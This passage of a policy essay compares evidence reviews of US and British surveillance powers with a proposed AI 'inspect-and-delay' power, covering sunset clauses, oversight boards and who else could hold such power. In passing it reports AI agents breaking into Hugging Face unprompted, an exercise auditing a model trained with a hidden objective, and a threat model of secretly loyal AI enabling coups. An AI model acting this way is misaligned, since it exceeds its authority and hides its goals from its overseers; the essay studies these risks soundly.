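The replacement's records also contained errors that kept recurring despite considerable effort by the NSA to fix them. AI inspectors would face a similar risk because they would depend heavily on logs that developers keep for their own purposes. Comey's prediction is also a warning, because he knew the old programme well and was still wrong about the new one.

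### A useful programme with a doubtful part

The Board was much more positive about the Section 702 programme for collecting foreigners' communications abroad. In 2014 it found that the programme had contributed to more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism and had helped uncover previously unknown plots. It also considered whether agencies could have obtained a court order for each target instead. As Anderson reports, the Board concluded that Section 702's less rigorous procedure let them start sooner and monitor far more people.

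The programme therefore worked partly because it had fewer safeguards. The same could be true of an AI safety power. An agency can stop a model faster if it doesn't need a judge's approval, so evidence of its speed may also be evidence that the company lost that protection.

When the Board reviewed Section 702 again in 2023, it concluded that the programme made the United States safer but also threatened privacy (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Report on Section 702*). All five members agreed that the programme was valuable, but two refused to sign the final report (The Washington Times, 2023). The Record's *Privacy watchdog chair Sharon Bradford Franklin on the fraught surveillance renewal debate* describes a split along party lines over new limits. The members had much the same evidence that the programme worked, but that evidence didn't settle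 how tightly to control it.

The Board also looked separately at searches of the collected messages for particular Americans. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, quotes the Board's finding that the FBI "struggled" to give examples of the unique value of these searches in criminal investigations. If the Board had judged only the programme as a whole, the programme's success against foreign terrorists would have hidden this. Inspections and delays should be judged separately for the same reason.

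### Anderson's sixty cases

In May 2016 the British government asked Anderson to evaluate the operational case for four "bulk" powers in a surveillance bill. Bulk powers let agencies collect data about large numbers of people, most of whom aren't suspects. His team of four questioned about 85 intelligence officials, watched analysts at work and examined about 60 case studies, checking many of them against reports written at the time. Anderson required the agencies to give "strict proof" of their claims.

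| Power | What the agencies do | Some of the evidence | Operational case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Collect messages, mainly to find threats overseas, and search them | Just under half of the intelligence reports of GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency, drew on it | Proven |
| Bulk acquisition | Collect telecoms companies' records of who contacted whom | MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 requests to see the data in 2015 | Proven |
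| Bulk personal datasets | Keep large databases about people | MI5 identified one extremist from a pool of about 27,000 people | Proven |
| Bulk equipment interference | Hack many devices abroad, sometimes before knowing whose they are | No uses yet, so hypothetical cases and two narrower hacking operations in Syria | "Not yet proven" |

For each case the agencies presented in detail, the team asked whether a less intrusive method could have produced the same result. After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, for example, GCHQ used bulk interception to locate the hostages within 72 hours and then learned that they were about to be killed. A warrant aimed at particular phones wasn't feasible there. Anderson concluded that without bulk interception one or more hostages would very probably have died before a rescue.

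MI6, the foreign intelligence service, claimed only that recruiting agents without bulk datasets would be slower and riskier. GCHQ said that 95 per cent of the cyber-attacks on Britain that the agencies detected in early 2016 came to light only through bulk interception. That figure leaves out the attacks that the agencies missed, so nobody can say what share of all attacks bulk interception revealed.

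The agencies chose the case studies, and each one described a success. Anderson recognised that a few success stories don't establish how useful a power is overall, so he asked for internal documents, including any that hurt the agencies' case. The agencies gave him a large quantity without redactions. Some recorded shortcomings in GCHQ's hacking, including computer failures it had unintentionally caused. These documents make his findings more credible, though they don't give a success rate.

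In the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, judged whether bulk powers worked and whether other means could have worked as well. He stressed that he was not asked whether the powers were proportionate, had adequate safeguards or should become law. He wrote that passing every intrusive power that helps to reduce crime would lead to a police state.

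### Why the reviewers disagreed

The American telephone programme and British bulk acquisition both put call records in a single database, but a review of the American programme found minimal value, while a review of the British power found that it had almost certainly helped to save lives. Anderson attributes the different findings to differences between the powers. The British data could include emails, texts and locations. British analysts could use it for much more than tracing contacts, and against spies as well as terrorists. They also used it far more often. MI5 made 20,042 requests in 2015, while the NSA searched for about 300 starting numbers in 2012.

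The reviewers also had different standards of success:

| Review | What counted as success | The comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone records, 2014 | A concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation | The FBI's existing methods | Minimal value |
| Their replacement, 2020 | Information that was new to the FBI | What the FBI already knew | New information in 2 of 15 reports |
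| Section 702, 2014 | Intelligence about terrorists, including unknown plots | A court order for each target | Substantial value |
| Section 702, 2023 | The same, with searches for Americans judged separately | Whether those searches added anything unique | Valuable overall, but doubtful for searches in criminal cases |
| British bulk powers, 2016 | A significant contribution at any stage of intelligence work | Targeted warrants, human agents and other methods | Three proven, one not yet |

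Anderson thought it simplistic to require that a power stop an attack on its own, because investigators usually combine many sources. He also counted benefits early in an investigation, such as ruling out a line of enquiry. The Board had found that investigators got this kind of benefit from the American programme when it showed that some plots had no link to the United States, but the Board doubted that this justified collecting everyone's call records. The programme might have looked somewhat better by Anderson's standard.

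Neither standard is obviously right for AI. A reviewer who counts only averted catastrophes will dismiss an inspectorate that gets dozens of flaws fixed, but almost any busy agency will pass if every contribution counts.

### Liberty's objections

Liberty (2016), a British civil-liberties group that had campaigned for the review, objected that Anderson had tested whether the powers were useful, when the law requires them to be strictly necessary. It argued that almost any surveillance power is useful, including cameras on every corner. A minister had promised in writing that the review would address necessity, but its terms of reference mentioned only the operational case.

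Anderson said he avoided the word "necessary" because people might take it to mean that the powers were proportionate or desirable. He still tested part of necessity by looking for less intrusive alternatives. But he didn't apply the "strict necessity" standard that the European Court of Human Rights had set in *Szabó* a few months earlier, so Liberty was right that his report left the legal question open.

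Liberty's complaint about the choice of alternatives is harder to answer. It had proposed that GCHQ filter the traffic on a cable and store only what matched its targets. Anderson considered warrants served on communications companies, but Liberty says he never considered this filter. According to his report, though, one of GCHQ's methods already selected messages by known identifiers at an early stage, and a former head of GCHQ had told Parliament that targeted collection couldn't reconstruct the past contacts of a newly discovered threat. So Liberty's filter could probably have replaced some bulk interception but not all of it, and the report doesn't show how much it could have replaced.

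Liberty also criticised the process. Anderson had two months, while the Board had taken at least six months to review a single power. Two of his three advisers had held senior posts at GCHQ or the National Crime Agency. He measured usefulness against a list of intelligence activities that the agencies wrote.

Anderson's answer on staffing is fairly good. Security clearance takes about six months, and the team couldn't have challenged GCHQ's technical claims without someone who knew its systems. His third adviser had spent years contesting secret evidence on behalf of suspects. His answer on the list is weaker. He asked the agencies for it because the government's own categories were incoherent, but he could have written the list himself. An AI reviewer would have the same staffing difficulty, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that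 build them.

### Loosening a proven power

Parliament put all four powers into the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Seven years later the Home Office wanted changes and asked Anderson to review them.

The main proposal was a lighter regime for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, endorsed it on condition that an independent judicial commissioner approve which datasets, or classes of dataset, qualify. Agencies also wanted to discover new suspects through wider use of internet connection records, which show which online services a device has contacted. Anderson supported this, but only for the intelligence agencies and only for national security and serious crime. Parliament enacted versions of both changes in 2024.

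This widening happened openly, with an independent reviewer, a public consultation and a vote. The openness was limited, because the Home Office chose the main topics, Anderson could publish less detail about them than he wished, and few people responded. Still, it was very different from an agency quietly stretching its mandate. Evidence that a power works can become a reason to relax its limits, because the agencies can point to what they would achieve with fewer delays. Critics who ask for proof that the inspect-and-delay power works should expect its supporters to use that proof again when they argue for widening it.

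### Reviewing an AI safety power

The surveillance reviews suggest what an independent reviewer should ask about the inspect-and-delay power:

1. How often do inspectors find a danger that is really there, and how often do they raise a false alarm?
2. What have they found that the developer, its auditors and voluntary government testers missed?
3. What did people do during each delay, and was the model safer at the end?
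4. Did the danger arise anyway, through a rival's model, a foreign one or the developer's own internal use?
5. Could a milder measure have achieved the same result?

Dangerous models are presumably rare, so questions about false alarms and missed dangers have to be answered with numbers. Suppose inspectors examine 200 models, of which two are dangerous. They recognise a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 5 per cent of the time. On average they will flag 1.6 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones, so about six in seven delays will fall on safe models. If the developers' own tests would have caught three-quarters of the dangerous models that the inspectors find, the inspectors will catch only 0.4 additional dangerous models on average. Preventing a mass-casualty attack could still justify these delays, but an agency that reported only its catches would make the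 power look much better than it was.

The reviewer should therefore define success before seeing any cases and draw a random sample from all inspections and delays, instead of letting the agency choose. Developers' records matter as much as the agency's, since they show what a company already knew and whether it fixed a flaw because inspectors were coming. Clearance should begin when the statute passes, so the reviewer can recruit people without ties to the agency. The reviewer also needs protection from dismissal, because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later lost most of its members.

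### What testing has shown by 2026

Outside testers can find harmful behaviour before a model is released, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. But the institute tests models by agreement, so its success is stronger evidence for testing than for a power to compel it. Such a power helps only when a developer refuses or restricts access.

Testers' level of access also seems to matter. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This result supports letting inspectors see a model's internal workings and training data, though one small exercise doesn't establish a detection rate.

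OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which suggests that developers' monitoring leaves gaps for inspectors to fill. METR examined the agents' messages afterwards, but by then it knew there was something to look for. A fairer test would give inspectors the logs of many evaluations, including that one, without telling them which had gone wrong.

There is much less evidence about delays. The nearest example is the June export-control order against Anthropic, and the Commerce Department hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether those 18 days made anyone safer. If Anthropic was right that other models on the market could do the same things, hackers could have used one of those instead.

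### When there are no case files

Anderson could check claims about hostages because people had been taken hostage. No AI system has caused the kind of catastrophe that the inspect-and-delay power is meant to prevent, so a reviewer has no past catastrophe to test the power against. Years without a disaster wouldn't show whether the agency had prevented one or there had been none to prevent.

David Anderson's review of bulk hacking is the closest precedent. No agency had used the power, so he examined narrower hacking operations, internal papers and hypothetical cases. He found it plausible that bulk hacking would sometimes succeed where nothing else could, and called for especially rigorous scrutiny. Liberty replied that plausible scenarios don't prove necessity. But Anderson had evidence from a closely related technique, since targeted hacking already contributed to about a fifth of GCHQ's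 intelligence reports. He also knew that the terrorists existed, whereas with AI both the power and the event it is meant to address are untested.

A reviewer can still test the steps between an inspection and a prevented catastrophe. Developers could build models with known dangers, as in the hidden-objective exercise, and mix them with safe ones. Officials could rehearse imposing a delay, from the first warning to the signed order. Reviewers could also study near misses to see whether inspectors' warnings came early enough and whether developers acted on them. Even if inspectors found all 20 planted dangers in a trial, the result would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a miss rate of about 14 per cent for such dangers. Real models may also have dangers that nobody thought to plant.

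The power prevents a catastrophe only if several steps all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of recognising a catastrophic model, and officials then have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it in time. Suppose also a 50 per cent chance that the developer can make it safe during the delay, and a 50 per cent chance that no other model causes the same disaster. The power then has an 18 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). Perfect inspectors would raise this only to 22.5 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate why better tests of inspectors can't justify delays on their own. Someone also has to show that 90 days is enough to repair a dangerous model, and that a rival won't release an equivalent one in the meantime.

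The case for delays seems "not yet proven" on the evidence so far, while inspections have somewhat better support. Parliament granted the bulk hacking power in 2016 despite the same verdict. Anderson had expected the agencies to use it only sparingly, but in December 2018 the security minister told Parliament's intelligence committee that GCHQ would need it for a larger share of its overseas operations than the government had envisaged. A legislature that grants an unproven power over AI could require a fresh review of the operational case after the first few delay orders, before officials come to depend on the power.

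## Which mistakes can be undone, and whether safeguards hold

A review of the first few delay orders is useful only if the legislature can still withdraw the power when the results are bad. Supporters of AI safety powers usually assume that it can. But both supporters and critics tend to compare the mildest mistake their own policy could cause with the worst mistake the other side's could cause. Supporters contrast a statute, which Congress can repeal, with deaths, which nobody can reverse. Critics contrast a model that its developer can recall with a dictatorship that may never end.

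### From a repealed law to a lasting dictatorship

| Mistake | What people can undo | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Congress grants a power and later repeals it | Future orders | Money and time that companies have already lost |
| Inspectors collect a company's records | They can delete the copies they know about | Other copies, and what readers remember |
| Officials silence the opposition | A later government can free prisoners and reopen newspapers | Elections that took place in the meantime |
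| A dictatorship entrenches itself | Past ones have fallen or softened | The lives it took, and possibly the regime itself |
| A developer releases a harmful model on its own servers | It can switch the model off | Harm that users have already done |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | The developer can improve its security | The copies |
| An AI-assisted attack kills many people | Survivors can rebuild | The deaths |

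A recall works well while a model runs only on its developer's servers. In June, for example, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in one night. But anyone who has stolen or downloaded a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can keep running it even if an agency orders a recall.

Repealing a power can also leave earlier damage in place. In *Back to Good*, Weitzman describes the national emergency that President Trump declared at the Mexican border in February 2019 to pay for a wall. Trump diverted $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects that year and another $7.2 billion from the Pentagon the following year. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, but he inherited construction contracts, maintenance costs and damage to wildlife.

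A mild mistake can also become hard to undo. Congress can repeal the inspect-and-delay power only while the power's opponents can still win votes, and an official could use delay orders to weaken them. Similarly, a developer can recall its model only until somebody copies the weights. Copying can happen overnight, while officials would usually need years to disable an opposition. For now, that difference favours supporters of the power.

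### The value of deciding later

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why a reversible choice is worth more when people expect to learn more later. Suppose a company can dam a wild valley now or in ten years. If it waits, it can still build the dam after learning what the valley is worth, whereas nobody can restore the valley once the dam is built. The gain from being able to act on what one learns is called option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Henry showed that people who compare average outcomes without accounting for what they will learn later choose the irreversible project too often.

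With AI, either granting or withholding a safety power may become irreversible. Suppose that in two years good evidence will show whether models are dangerous enough to justify the inspect-and-delay power, and that both answers look equally likely today. If models are that dangerous, having the power from then on is worth 10. If they aren't, officials will mostly use the power against critics, which is worth −8. Not having it is worth 0. Assume that any good and harm the power does in the first two years cancel out.

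Someone who had to decide once and for all would grant the power and get an average of 1. Someone who could see the evidence and then choose freely would get 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5, so the option to choose after seeing the evidence is worth 4.

But Congress may not be able to change its decision later. Suppose that after a permanent grant there is a 50 per cent chance that the holder becomes too strong to remove, which reduces the average from 5 to 1. Suppose also that after a refusal there is a 30 per cent chance that someone copies a dangerous model's weights before Congress acts, which makes the power useless and reduces the average to 0. A temporary grant, which ends after two years unless Congress renews it, might cut the chance of entrenchment to 10 per cent. It would also lower the average by, say, 0.4, because good engineers avoid an agency that may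 close and Congress may let a useful power lapse by accident.

| Choice today | Chance that nobody can reverse it | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent grant | 50% | 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.0 |
| Refusal | 30% | 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 |
| Temporary grant | 10% | 5 − 0.1 × 4 − 0.4 = 4.2 |

Refusal is now better than a permanent grant, although the grant was better as a one-off decision. The temporary grant is better than both, but not under all assumptions. Refusal is better if the chance of losing control of a dangerous model in the next two years is below 16 per cent, or if the sunset clause fails to remove the holder more than about 27 per cent of the time. If nobody learns anything in two years, the temporary grant only postpones a decision that will be just as uncertain. The case for it therefore depends on the tests a reviewer would run and on whether sunset clauses work.

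### Ruling without helpers

Advanced AI could make entrenchment much more likely. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse to obey. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a leader no longer needs the consent of soldiers and officials once AI systems can do their work. Developers could make the systems loyal to one person, perhaps secretly, and a small group with exclusive access to the strongest systems could overpower everyone else.

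Such a regime might also avoid the changes of leader that, according to Bryan Caplan, softened earlier regimes. AI systems that enforce a founder's instructions don't grow old, and they could read everyone's messages at little cost.

The argument is speculative, and the events of 2026 count partly against it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and a ruler who can't control his AI agents can't rely on them as an army. But researchers are trying to make AI systems obey their operators more reliably, and success would remove this obstacle unless the systems also refused unlawful orders.

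The inspect-and-delay power doesn't give officials command of any AI system, but a government could use delays to gain an advantage if it held back everyone else's models while its own agencies used the best ones. Inspections could reduce the danger, because inspectors might discover a model's secret loyalty, much as most of the teams in Anthropic's 2025 exercise discovered a hidden objective.

If the argument is right, a power that Congress could easily withdraw in 2028 might be impossible to withdraw in 2036. That favours granting such powers for short terms, because a ten-year sunset clause could take effect after the officials it was meant to restrain had stopped needing anyone's help.

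### Twenty-five years of sunset clauses

Congress put a sunset clause on 16 sections of the PATRIOT Act in 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The National Security Agency used one of the other two to collect telephone records, and Congress extended that section nine times before it lapsed in March 2020. Congress also gave Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act three long renewals, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and four short ones.

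Legislators ought to renew a power that works, so frequent renewal doesn't prove that sunset clauses fail. A better test is what legislators do when evidence suggests that a power isn't working. An independent board reported in January 2014 that the telephone programme had achieved little. The section of law that authorised it expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The deadline forced a decision, but the programme had run for 17 months after the board's report.

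The 2024 renewal of Section 702 shows that legislators can use a renewal deadline to expand a power as well as restrict it. They tightened the rules for searching Americans' messages but also expanded the definition of the companies that must help with interception. Opponents feared that small businesses would have to take part. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the Justice Department assured the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it applied the new definition only to services that a court ruling had unexpectedly excluded.

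In April 2026 the section came up for renewal again:

| Date in 2026 | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 17 April | Moved the expiry date from 20 to 30 April |
| 29 April | The House voted 235–191 for a renewal to April 2029, attached to an unrelated bill |
| 30 April | Passed a 45-day extension instead, by 261–111 in the House |
| 5 June | The Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the House's renewal |
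| 11 June | The House rejected another short extension, 198–218 |

Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) covers the first extension, and KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) covers the second. Republican defectors had already defeated five-year and 18-month renewals. The law expired for the first time on 12 June, as DiMolfetta (2026) had expected in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*.

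The final attempt failed largely because of who would hold the power. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing-finance regulator with no demonstrated national-security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) quotes a senior Democrat as saying the two parties had been "on the cusp" of a deal until then. The sunset clause therefore let legislators respond when the holder changed, which would have been much harder under a permanent statute.

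But the surveillance continued, because the surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March and the law lets agencies finish a year that the court has approved, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. The new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The grace period ends on 17 March 2027. It has a reasonable purpose, since almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained information from the programme and a sudden stop could be dangerous. A 90-day delay of a model needs no grace period, so a statute could make every delay order expire when the power does.

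Supporters of Section 702 want to attach its renewal to a bill that Congress can't easily reject. Senator Mark Warner said this was the only way to renew it in 2026. More than two dozen groups signed a letter against using the annual defence bill or any similar measure, because legislators wouldn't openly debate and vote on reforms (Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*). A sunset clause can't stop a later Congress from renewing a power this way, since one Congress can't bind the next.

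Other countries have weaker records. In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson describes how France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the 2015 attacks, renewed it for two years, and then put several of its measures into permanent law. Israel has regularly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Johnson thinks Germany does somewhat better because its constitution defines four kinds of emergency with explicit requirements and time limits, but he doesn't consider sunset clauses a "silver bullet".

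Even so, a sunset clause is much stronger than a right to repeal, because a president can veto a repeal but not an expiry. Both houses of Congress voted twice to end Trump's border emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. Under the original National Emergencies Act of 1976, simple majorities could have ended it without his signature. Congress changed that after *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision against such legislative vetoes, so it now needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency if the president objects.

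### Boards that a president can empty

In early 2025 Trump removed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. Its chair had already planned to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained. According to The Record, the board could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue approved work. The board still had enough expertise for its staff to produce the 2026 report on Section 702, but it couldn't choose a new subject, which is what a watchdog most needs to do when a new abuse appears.

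LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 a district judge ruled that the removals were unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court expected the government to win, mainly because the board's statute doesn't restrict the president's power to remove members, and because the board advises rather than decides cases, so judges shouldn't infer a restriction. The board's loss of a quorum didn't change the result. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026) reported on the oral argument.

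Clearer wording won't protect most agencies, though it might have protected the board. Congress had explicitly said that a president could remove Federal Trade Commission members only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Trump fired two anyway because their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the limits on removal were unconstitutional. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*, the decision affects more than two dozen agencies, although the Court treated a governor of the Federal Reserve differently.

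*Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes the justices as leaving room to protect the members of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". An agency that can delay a model exercises executive power, so Congress probably can't stop a president from firing its head. A separate board that only reads files and publishes reports might qualify for the exception if its statute said so. Even then, a president could refuse to fill its seats.

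### Judges who see part of the file

A president can't fire federal judges, so judicial review survives where an independent board doesn't. It protected Anthropic in one court, but judges may defer to the government, as they did in the second Anthropic ruling. They can also take too long. The Supreme Court agreed to review the border-wall spending only in October 2020, then cancelled the argument after Biden took office. By then, the government had been diverting money for more than a year.

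Two safeguards can also fail together. Judges Katsas and Rao, who upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, had also sat on the panel that kept LeBlanc and Felten off the board. They may have been right both times, but a legislator who counts judicial review and an independent board as separate protections overestimates them if the same judges decide how much protection each provides.

Secrecy weakens judicial review further. In March 2026, the surveillance court let collection continue but objected to filters that agencies had used to search Americans' messages without logging the searches. Officials had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, but two senators complained in late October that officials had published neither, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Legislators therefore had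 to vote on renewal without the ruling most relevant to it. Requiring independent approval before an order to delay takes effect would help, and European courts might also demand it, but a judge would still depend on what the agency chose to put in the file.

### What inspectors can't see, they can't pass on

Technical limits can prevent officials from collecting certain information at all, while a legal ban on using it can be broken. During the pandemic, Germany's official warning app kept records of encounters on people's phones, so there was no central list for police to request. Luca, a private app for registering visits to restaurants, kept encrypted records that health offices could unlock. German law barred the police from using those records, but in 2021 police in Mainz got them through the local health office to find witnesses to a man's fatal fall outside a pub.

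AI inspectors could work under similar limits. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store fingerprints of a model's weights at intervals during training. The developer would later supply a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the training in a secure facility to check the record, without taking the weights away. More simply, inspectors could run their tests on the developer's computers and leave with only the results.

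Limiting inspectors' access protects secrets but can also hide dangers, as it did for the one team that failed in the 2025 exercise. It would be better to let inspectors see a lot inside the building but take little out. Technical limits also don't prevent abusive delays, because an official can order one without any data.

A government can also order a company to remove a technical limit. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for online backups from British customers. According to press reports, ministers had secretly demanded access. The limit did not hold, but customers could see that Apple had removed it.

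### A holder who wants them gone

| Safeguard | A president's quickest way round it | Whose help he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board | Fire the members or leave seats empty | Nobody's, if the courts allow it |
| Right of repeal | Veto the repeal | Just over a third of one house |
| Sunset clause | Attach the renewal to an essential bill | A majority in both houses |
| Judge's approval | Leave evidence out of the file or claim an emergency | The judge's |
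| Technical limit | Order the developer to change its systems | The developer's |

A short sunset clause is the hardest safeguard for the executive branch to defeat on its own, because the power expires unless Congress renews it. Section 702 expired even though Trump's party controlled both houses. That wasn't a clean test of whether a determined president could secure a renewal, since Trump supported an 18-month renewal in April but said in June that he opposed any renewal without his elections bill. A president with a disciplined majority could probably get almost any power renewed.

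The choice of safeguard should depend on which harms officials can't undo. They can lift a delay, so a judge's approval and a two-year term may be enough protection for a developer that can survive the wait. A small laboratory may need a hearing within days. Nobody can reliably take back a leaked description of a model's weaknesses, so the limit on copying such descriptions has to be in place before the first inspection. An independent board's reports are useful, but the board shouldn't be the only body able to stop an abuse.

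None of this would restrain a president who ignored a court order and kept the agency running after its statute had expired. The outcome would then depend on whether inspectors, police and engineers continued to work for him. Their ability to refuse is the check that advanced AI might remove.

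## Who holds power if the state is refused it

A legislator who trusts none of these safeguards can vote against creating an AI safety agency. But somebody will still decide which dangerous models people may use, and whoever decides deserves as much suspicion as the agency would.

In a 1969 article, the economist Harold Demsetz criticised Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets put too little money into research and that governments or other non-profit bodies should finance more of it. Demsetz replied that Arrow had compared real markets with an ideal, without asking whether real governments would do any better. He called this the "nirvana" approach, and economists now call it the nirvana fallacy. He described three errors behind it: assuming that an alternative must be better because the present arrangement is flawed, forgetting what must be given up for the alternative, and expecting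 people to behave better than they do.

Both sides can make these errors about AI. A supporter of a new agency may point out that OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, then assume that inspectors would have been quicker. A critic may point to the officials who punished Anthropic, then assume that refusing to create the agency would stop those officials from interfering with AI companies.

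The law professor Neil Komesar built a method around the same complaint in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He compares markets, legislatures and courts by who takes part in each and how hard it is for them to find out what is going on and act on it. He warns that these institutions tend to get worse together, because a problem too complicated for customers is often hard for judges and legislators too. So a critic of the inspect-and-delay power needs to show more than that nobody could supervise it properly, because if the reason is that few people outside the companies understand the models, the companies will be hard to supervise as well.

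Someone still has to decide which alternatives are realistic, and a supporter can make almost any power look attractive by comparing it with a bad enough alternative. Congress can also change the alternatives, for instance by narrowing the president's export powers.

### Five other holders

| Who could hold the power | Who can check them | How they could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A few AI companies | Boards, staff, customers, courts and state regulators | Hide test results, release a dangerous model, or build one that secretly serves its makers |
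| The president, using other laws or informal pressure | Courts if a company sues, and Congress if it can override a veto | Approve allies' models and hold back critics' |
| The military and intelligence agencies | The president and congressional committees, mostly in secret | Keep the strongest models for themselves |
| Foreign governments | Their own institutions, and other countries through diplomacy | Censor models, steal them or cut off other countries |
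| Anyone who can run an open model | Police, usually after a crime | Remove the safeguards and use the model for an attack |

The companies already have most of this power. Amodei and Altman both promote outside evaluation firms, but their companies can limit what the evaluators see or stop using them, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) calls the concentration of power among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent AI risk, but rejects Senator Sanders's proposal that the government take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

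Private companies' power can also restrain the state. Because Anthropic controlled Claude, it could refuse to let the Pentagon use the model for mass surveillance of Americans. An official able to delay Anthropic's next release would have had another way to pressure the company to agree.

Military and intelligence agencies would gain from seeing models first. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that Trump's June executive order doesn't say when the government's early access to a model ends or when the public's begins. The NSA, which assesses the models, also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might prefer to exploit flaws the models find rather than have them fixed. There is no public evidence that it has done this.

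Americans who worry about foreign governments usually mean China. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that Beijing can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products may output. For people outside the United States, the US government is also a foreign government, and its June export order cut off Anthropic's newest models worldwide. Governments can also steal a model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from well-resourced states without government help. An inspectorate might provide that help, or its files might give spies another target.

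Refusing the agency would make much less difference to foreign open models, whose weights anyone can download. An American inspectorate couldn't enter a Chinese laboratory or recall copies from people's computers. In June, The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* described Chinese open models as slightly behind the leading American ones. The inspect-and-delay power could hold back an American company's open release for 90 days, but it wouldn't stop people from downloading a similar model already released abroad.

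### What filled the gap in 2026

Congress created no safety agency in 2026, so the year is a rough test of what happens without one.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order authorises no licensing, but has the NSA set a classified threshold for which models it covers and has officials help choose the trusted partners who receive those models early. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order thereby created the basis for a mandatory system, because a regulator would need the same kind of benchmark.

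Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the president now controls releases without any statute. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

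Fear may not fully explain why OpenAI agreed. On the day Trump signed his order, the company published a paper in which it called for mandatory tests before release and argued that democratic governments should make safety decisions. The Decoder attributes this to both safety concerns and business interests, since large companies can afford reviews more easily than small ones. A company that wants government approval may behave the same way as one that fears punishment, so OpenAI's cooperation is weak evidence of coercion.

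The administration finished its evaluation framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By 13 October it still hadn't published the framework, and Conner (2026) was asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who could read it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had already read it in a preview that largely left out open-source developers.

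Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened, but because the framework is secret, the public might not find out if it did.

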